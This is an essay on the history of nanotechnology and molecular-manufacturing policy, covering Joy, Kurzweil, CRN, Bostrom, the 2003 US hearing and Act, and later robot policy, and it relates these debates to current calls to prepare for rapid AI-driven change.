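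To show what such a period would be like, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, the American government would have chosen a much riskier course.

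The danger is that technology would accelerate while elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would take about as long as they do now. If a treaty needed five years of talks, fifty years' worth of new technology would arrive before anyone signed it. CRN's fourth premise becomes more important in such a world, because the lead time stays the same while technology speeds up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also address an objection that CRN never had to face. If AI will soon be much cleverer than people, why not leave these problems to it? They agree that this is often the right choice. Someone searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, may find that AI soon makes the effort pointless. But they identify several cases in which waiting would be a mistake:

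- **The problem comes first.** A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the more capable AI that could have helped to stop them.
- **The opportunity closes.** Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and early rules can last. The last major international agreement on outer space stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **The work is slow.** New institutions take years to negotiate, and a head of government who has never thought about the subject can't learn it in a week.
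- **Nobody knows who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has little reason to share.

Nanotechnology mostly fails these tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse count atomically precise manufacturing among the destructive technologies an intelligence explosion might bring, but they expect it late in the process, when people could use very capable AI to deal with it. They therefore see "limited value in preparing now", apart from having at least some people develop expertise. Their conclusion is the opposite of CRN's, even though AI has made an early nanofactory more likely. It would be wrong if nanofactories came before such capable AI, or if the people in charge could not trust their AI or refused to listen to it.

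Robots come earlier than molecular nanotechnology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers can already make flying drones the size of a bumblebee, and calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Building them doesn't require a nanofactory, and defending against a swarm currently costs much more than launching one. The opportunity to set limits on such weapons may pass before AI is capable enough to help.

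## What did they ask governments to do, and what did governments do?

People who expected molecular nanotechnology at about the same time gave governments opposite advice. Some wanted to give up the research, while others wanted a large, open project to finish it sooner. Governments did neither. They funded nanoscale technology, debated whether tiny particles were poisonous, and did almost nothing about assemblers and nanofactories. In 2003, the US Congress considered an official study of whether molecular manufacturing would work, then dropped the idea.

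### Joy's relinquishment

The best-known call to stop came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years and expected computers powerful enough for human-level robots by 2030, both close to Kurzweil's dates.

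Joy argued that people have to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He compared the new technologies with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find. The new technologies would require little besides knowledge, and their products might copy themselves, so a small group could do as much damage as an army. Relinquishment would need inspections like those for biological weapons, on a far larger scale, and a code of conduct under which scientists refused to work on weapons of mass destruction.

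Kurzweil answered Joy in written testimony to Congress, published in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). He agreed that the dangers were real, and wrote that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because hundreds of groups were each making something slightly smaller for their own reasons, and stopping them all would take a totalitarian government. He also thought a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise.

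This argument is convincing for nanoscale technology, broadly defined, but much less so for assemblers. A chip maker can shrink a transistor without building a machine that copies itself, so a government could ban self-copying machines and still allow smaller transistors. Kurzweil supported narrow bans of this kind, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and said that he and Joy differed mainly over how narrow the bans should be.

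Joy's favourite precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. It helped bring about a worldwide ban in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous programme. Relinquishment can therefore lead most countries to stop, which is valuable, but it can also leave the technology with those who cheat.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute wanted developers to continue the research and give up particular designs. Its guidelines grew out of a workshop in 1999, and Kurzweil listed the main ones for the committee:

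- No artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Copying should require materials that do not occur in nature.
- Designers should limit how far a replicating system can spread and make it traceable.
- Products should have no ability to copy themselves.
- Developers should share the means of molecular manufacturing only with responsible people who have accepted the guidelines.

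Another safeguard, which Ralph Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", would store the instructions for self-copying outside the machine. Each device would have to get them from a secure central computer, so an operator could stop the copying by ending the transmission. Bacteria can't be stopped this way because they carry their own DNA.

Kurzweil thought these rules would probably prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks. An attacker could alter a device so that it kept its instructions. A designer could give the device too little memory to hold them all, but the attacker could add more. The designer could also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but people had already broken that kind of protection on music files. He concluded that defenders would have to keep improving their methods indefinitely.

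The guidelines were also voluntary, and nobody had a replicator to which they applied. They were therefore easy to accept in 2003, but no company had yet had to choose between following them and pursuing a profitable design. Some people trying to build molecular machines wanted no compulsory rules. James Von Ehr, who founded Zyvex to develop an assembler, said in a 2005 interview that it was "too early to regulate", according to the Foresight Institute. He feared that early regulation would stop people from innovating.

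### CRN's restricted nanofactories

CRN did not think voluntary rules would be enough. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises Chris Phoenix's view that controlling the technology would probably require some sort of international administration. Phoenix wanted high-level policymakers to start planning at once.

CRN proposed a plan to avoid both a free-for-all and a ban. A single international programme would develop the first nanofactories, and an administration would then let people around the world use them. Built-in restrictions would limit each nanofactory to approved products, so a family could print a water filter or a computer but not a missile. Since most people could get what they wanted legally, fewer would turn to a black market.

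CRN's plan depends on the locks that restrict each nanofactory. If one owner removed them, and each unrestricted nanofactory could make another in a day, there could be over a billion after thirty days if they had enough material. Ordinary product safety rules can work despite some cheating because one illegal factory makes a limited number of goods. CRN's administration would have had to prevent nearly every breach, or find and destroy the copies within days.

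CRN wanted international control to prevent a monopoly, but the controlling body would itself have had a monopoly on deciding what everyone on Earth could manufacture. Before the first nanofactory existed, the body's members would have had to agree on who would appoint the inspectors and who would approve the products.

### Bostrom's advice on the order of technologies

In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative to simply stopping or continuing technological development. He doubted that anyone could block a useful technology for ever, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. He argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before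 many countries or groups had the weapons.

Bostrom added in 2003 that superintelligence should preferably come before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people handle nanotechnology but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both dangers one after the other. Yudkowsky had put the two in the same order in 1999.

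The principle is easiest to apply when the protective technology has no obvious harmful use, as with vaccine factories and air filters. A defence against hostile nanomachines would probably consist of other nanomachines, so hurrying to build it would mean hurrying to build assemblers. Joy also worried that such an "immune system" might attack what it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil replied that people are better off with an immune system even though it sometimes causes disease, but he agreed that it was too early to design defences against machines nobody could describe. He expected such defences to be needed by the late 2010s.

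### The ETC Group's moratorium

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation with no connection to transhumanism, campaigns on technology and poverty. In early 2003 it called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments had set up an open international process to evaluate them.

ETC discussed self-copying machines, but its case for a moratorium did not depend on them. Companies were already selling sunscreens and cosmetics that contained engineered particles, and toxicologists had barely studied what those particles did in the body. A moratorium would have stopped harmless products along with harmful ones, and it would have done little about nanofactories, since a laboratory could develop one without selling any nanomaterials.

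### Why similar dates led to opposite advice

| Proposal | When the technology might come | What to do about the work | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Assemblers by about 2020 | Give up the most dangerous parts | Inspections and a scientists' code |
| Foresight Institute | Within a few decades | Continue in the open | Designs that cannot spread by themselves |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | 2020s | Continue | Constantly improving defences |
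| CRN, 2003 | 2010 to 2020 | Develop through one international programme | Restricted nanofactories |
| Bostrom, 2002 | No date | Change the order | Protective technologies first |
| ETC Group, 2003 | Nanomaterials already on sale | Stop new commercial production | Safety evaluation |

Joy and Kurzweil predicted dates for assemblers that were only a few years apart, but they disagreed about whether defenders could keep up with attackers. Joy thought one successful attack with a self-copying weapon might be irreversible. Kurzweil thought Joy was imagining future weapons "released on today's unprepared world", and he expected defences to improve too.

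Kurzweil's main evidence was the history of computer viruses. People had once feared that viruses would destroy the Internet, but unlicensed, unregulated programmers had kept them to a nuisance. The political scientist Langdon Winner objected at the House Committee on Science hearing that computer viruses stay inside computer systems, whereas nanomachines might enter our bodies and the environment. This is a serious weakness in the analogy, because nobody can restore a person or a forest from a backup as an office can restore an infected computer.

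Advocates also disagreed about whether delay makes people safer. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, told the committee that it could make them less safe. A project to build a nanofactory in 2003 would have had to be large, so other countries could have watched it. As laboratory tools improved, a smaller group could do the same work somewhere hard to monitor. She therefore thought the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project that everyone could inspect, and cited estimates of 10 to 15 years.

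Her argument is reasonable if somebody is bound to build a nanofactory soon. If not, a crash programme would create the danger it was meant to control. Twenty-three years later, better tools have made the first steps possible for one company in Ottawa, but nobody is close to completing a nanofactory in secret, so the delay has not yet reduced safety much.

### The House hearing of April 2003

The committee held its hearing on 9 April 2003 to consider the social effects of nanotechnology before it voted on a research bill. According to Kurzweil, Joy's essay had partly inspired the hearing. The four witnesses were Kurzweil, Peterson, Winner and Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University.

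Based on his figures for the shrinking of technology, Kurzweil said the "golden age" of nanotechnology was a couple of decades away. He thought existing food, drug and environmental rules were sufficient for the particles already on sale. When the chairman asked about the most serious concern, Kurzweil conceded that those rules might need some strengthening to deal with particles small enough to get into the brain.

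He wanted Congress to deal with the biological danger first. Terrorists might soon be able to engineer a virus without Food and Drug Administration approval, while scientists working on a treatment would face regulation at every step. He asked for faster approval and much more money for drugs that work against many viruses. This was probably the most useful advice anyone gave that day, because it dealt with a technology that already existed and the drugs would help against natural epidemics even if no terrorist ever attacked.

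The witnesses disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing was possible. In his written testimony, Kurzweil described a consensus that it was. Peterson, another advocate, wrote that the lack of a consensus was blocking both a development project and any useful study of the social effects. She asked Congress for a review in which supporters and critics would present their cases to unbiased physicists. Colvin said that most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines, and pointed out that the government's list of nanotechnology goals did not include such machines.

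Colvin was more worried about particles. Nobody knew whether the nanoscale ceramics in sunscreen were safe. The government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on nanotechnology that year, and she guessed that less than 1% of it would go to social, ethical and environmental questions. The Environmental Protection Agency had about $5 million a year for nanotechnology and had only just set aside $500,000 to study the technology's environmental impact. Colvin suggested copying the Human Genome Project, which had spent 3 to 5% of its budget on such questions. Kurzweil supported a similar share.

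Winner proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, who would question the researchers and then write recommendations. He did not want to leave the questions to experts, and he warned against a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act", because ethicists who work closely with scientists tend to avoid awkward subjects and rarely say no. He also objected to calling a technology inevitable, since that implies the public has nothing left to decide. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican from California, replied that the citizen panels would give a forum to "the very nuts" who had turned Europe against genetically modified food.

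Near the end, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked each witness how long it would be before some branch of nanotechnology produced an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Peterson said 25 to 30 years, and Colvin said 45. Winner said he hoped it would never happen and asked why public money should pay for a race of "post-humans". Members of Congress seldom heard such forecasts in 2003, and Peterson said she was surprised the question came up.

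Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat whose district included Rice, then tried to reserve 5% of the research money for social and ethical studies. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reports that the committee voted this down. Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, only six years before the United States used them, and Sherman argued that today's scientists owed the public more notice.

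Winner had more success. According to NetFuture (2003), a newsletter for which he wrote a column, the bill that the House passed in May included his proposal for citizens' panels, "much to everybody's surprise".

### How "manufacturing" became "self-assembly"

The House bill also called for a study of molecular manufacturing, similar to Peterson's review. The study would try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible, estimate how long it might take, and propose a research agenda. If Congress had kept this passage, advocates would have had an official answer on feasibility, which their whole case depended on.

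The U.S. Congress changed the proposed study of molecular manufacturing before passing the final bill. Section 5(b) of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) orders a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible for making materials and devices. That term sounds similar, but it refers to letting molecules arrange themselves, which chemists had been doing for years.

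Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that had advised Congress to drop the original study, gave the industry's explanation. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The same post quotes a journalist who suspected "some savvy bill writer" of swapping "assembly" for "replication".

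CRN protested in Nanotechnology Now (2003) that the new name was "similar enough to fool people". It argued that only a study could show what molecular manufacturing could do and when, and that suppressing discussion might be dangerous. Even some industry commentators found the result absurd, and one newsletter, quoted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly*, compared it to a study of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

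Modzelewski was right that few mainstream scientists took Drexler's proposals seriously, but that was a poor reason to cancel a study. An independent panel could have rejected the proposals with more authority than a trade group. The companies he represented sold coatings and powders, and they presumably did not want customers or investors to associate those products with grey goo. Peterson had seen the same problem as a reason for a study, telling the committee that fear of distant forms of nanotechnology was already spreading to ordinary ones and that a proper review could calm it.

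### What the 2003 Act did

The Senate passed the final bill on 18 November 2003, the House passed it two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December. The bill authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was under $25 million, or about 0.7%. A 5% set-aside would have been roughly $184 million.

Congress kept some of the more futuristic concerns. It told the programme to ensure that researchers considered ethical and social issues, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", which is very close to Sherman's question. It also allowed for citizens' panels, though only "as appropriate", and provided for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study the effects on society and recommend ways to prevent problems. In 2005 the National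 Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology in society, which did much of this work.

In Section 5(c), Congress ordered a second one-time study, on whether the country needed standards or strategies for responsible development. The topics included self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into nature and defensive technologies. This request is odder because Congress had already decided not to ask whether anyone could build such machines.

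The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* included both studies in the council's first review of the whole programme. The review was due by June 2005, but the council only began work in February 2005 and published it in 2006. The committee went beyond self-assembly and held a meeting on molecular manufacturing. According to the Foresight Institute, David Berube, a University of South Carolina professor who attended, thought the advocates "presented a very strong case".

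Despite the change of wording, the advocates got a hearing and a recommendation to fund relevant experiments, but not the timetable and research agenda that the House had wanted. The committee found that nobody could reliably predict how well such factories would work, so a different title for the study would probably not have produced a date either, though it might have made the recommendation harder for the funding agencies to overlook.

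### The British report of 2004

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the benefits and risks of nanotechnology, partly because of public alarm over grey goo. Their report, published in July 2004, focused on particles rather than self-copying machines.

It rejected ETC's call for a moratorium, but its recommendations were fairly strict. It said regulators should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if they had already approved it in bulk. It also said companies should list nanoparticles among a product's ingredients, and independent scientists should assess the particles before they went on sale. Finally, it recommended that people avoid releasing loose manufactured particles into the environment until more was known.

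These answers were sensible but did not address the question Joy and CRN had asked. The European Union later adopted part of the approach, and since 2013 it has required cosmetics makers to print the word "nano" after any ingredient in nanomaterial form. The rule helps shoppers choose a sunscreen but does not apply to machines that build things atom by atom.

### The Singularity in a congressional study

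In March 2007 the Singularity itself appeared in an official American document. The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), by the committee's senior economist Joseph Kennedy, has the subtitle "The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think". Kennedy took four generations of nanotechnology from Mihail Roco, who had led the government's coordinating group, and added a fifth:

- **Passive nanostructures, 2000–2005:** materials such as the particles in sunscreen.
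- **Active nanostructures, 2005–2010:** materials that respond to their surroundings, such as a particle that finds a tumour and releases a drug.
- **Systems of nanosystems, 2010–2015:** many small devices that work together.
- **Molecular nanosystems, 2015–2020:** devices designed molecule by molecule.
- **The Singularity, 2020 and beyond:** a period when intelligent machines make discoveries too complex for people.

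Kennedy cited Kurzweil for the last stage but dated it twenty-five years earlier than Kurzweil's 2045, although his introduction mentions the middle of the century. He also wrote, mistakenly, that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where growth becomes almost infinite. A quantity that doubles every two years does so at every point on the curve.

His recommendations were much more modest. He wanted companies to label products that contain nanomaterials, state the particle size, and give the FDA the results of any safety tests. The FDA should then immediately publish any clear evidence of harm. He also wanted the national nanotechnology programme to have its own budget, and thought it would be worthwhile to spend more than the roughly $35 million a year then going to health and environmental research.

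Kennedy's recommendation of better labels on face cream was consistent with his caution about the Singularity, a predicted end to ordinary human history that he presented only as something "some observers forecast". He also expected daily life to change more slowly than science, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Offices, for example, had needed more than a decade to go from replacing typewriters to rebuilding their supply chains around the Internet.

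Kennedy also doubted that governments could steer technology at all. Responding to Joy's fears, he wrote that most scientists had discredited grey goo and that nobody knew how to make self-replicating machines anyway. He considered engineered pathogens a real concern that somebody would have to address. He thought a superior machine intelligence might well arrive, but that society had always found ways to manage the dangers of new technology. He could not see how to avoid the risks of engineered pathogens or machine intelligence without also giving up the benefits. He thought markets would guide the future at least as well as any political process.

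This position is coherent, but it relies mainly on history, and Joy's point was that self-copying weapons and superhuman minds have no precedent. Kennedy also observed that policymakers had "relatively little serious debate" about long-term threats to humanity. Their serious arguments were about the safety of particles and the role of the public, which his recommendations also address.

### Nanotechnology policy since 2008

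The American programme has continued largely unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains that many parts of the 2003 Act have no end date, although its funding authorisations for the agencies ran only to 2008. Congress kept providing money each year after that. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology's *Report to the President and Congress on the Fifth Assessment* (2014) puts federal spending at more than $20 billion over 13 years.

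The council, a group of scientists and executives who advise the president, wanted the programme to concentrate on commercial products and organise its work around a few "Grand Challenges". Its examples were cheaper desalination, refrigeration without greenhouse gases, 3D printing at the nanoscale and a treatment for at least one major cancer. In 2015 the White House chose a new kind of computer as the challenge. In 2003, by contrast, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson had suggested "the digital control of matter" by 2025 as the programme's moonshot, the Foresight Institute reported.

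The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, as amended through December 2022, remains the basic U.S. law and still contains the odd wording of 2003. Congress has since changed the reviews from every three years to every four, so the statute now calls for the one-time study of self-assembly in the "first quadrennial review", even though the National Research Council finished that study long ago.

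Governments have put small amounts of money into atomically precise manufacturing, mostly for other reasons. In 2008 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the state of Texas backed a project led by Zyvex to build with silicon atoms. The US Department of Energy held a workshop on the subject in 2015 and later funded a handful of projects, hoping to save energy in industry. Canada's innovation fund helped pay for the carbon experiments of 2026. None of these programmes included rules on self-copying machines, and no government has created anything like the international administration CRN proposed.

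### Policy on robots

Governments have paid far more attention to robots than to molecular nanotechnology, mainly as products to sell and machines that might injure someone. In 2023 China's industry ministry published a plan for humanoid robots that called for mass production by 2025 and a much larger industry by 2027. Chinese factories now make most of the world's humanoids, which fits the plan, though companies had strong reasons of their own to build them.

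The European Union replaced its machinery law the same year. The new regulation requires an outside body to check safety systems that can change their own behaviour through machine learning. This addresses the risk that a robot will learn something its maker did not expect and hurt a worker, but not the risk of an industrial explosion, in which robots that worked perfectly would cause trouble by doubling in number every year.

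It would be hard to write a law on that today, because nobody knows which machines would do the doubling. Governments could still get some warning at little cost by counting the general-purpose robots that factories make each year and measuring how much of the work in those factories is done by robots. In 2026 the best counts of humanoid shipments differed by a factor of two.

### What current calls for preparation ask for

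Most people who now urge governments to prepare for rapid technological change ask them to control AI. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, the main limits would fall on AI, though a country would also have to manage robots and fast-growing industry during the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention atomically precise manufacturing, but only as a low priority.

Current writers mostly expect superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, whether or not anyone plans it that way. Bostrom recommended roughly the same order, but for a different reason. Current writers want controls on superintelligence because they expect it to produce the other technologies.

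Controlling AI is also more practical for now than controlling molecular manufacturing. Officials can identify the companies that train the most capable models and the data centres they use. An inspector would have far fewer signs of molecular manufacturing to look for. The best-known laboratory in that field uses microscopes that can place a few dozen atoms, and licensing that equipment would mostly burden people trying to make quantum computers.
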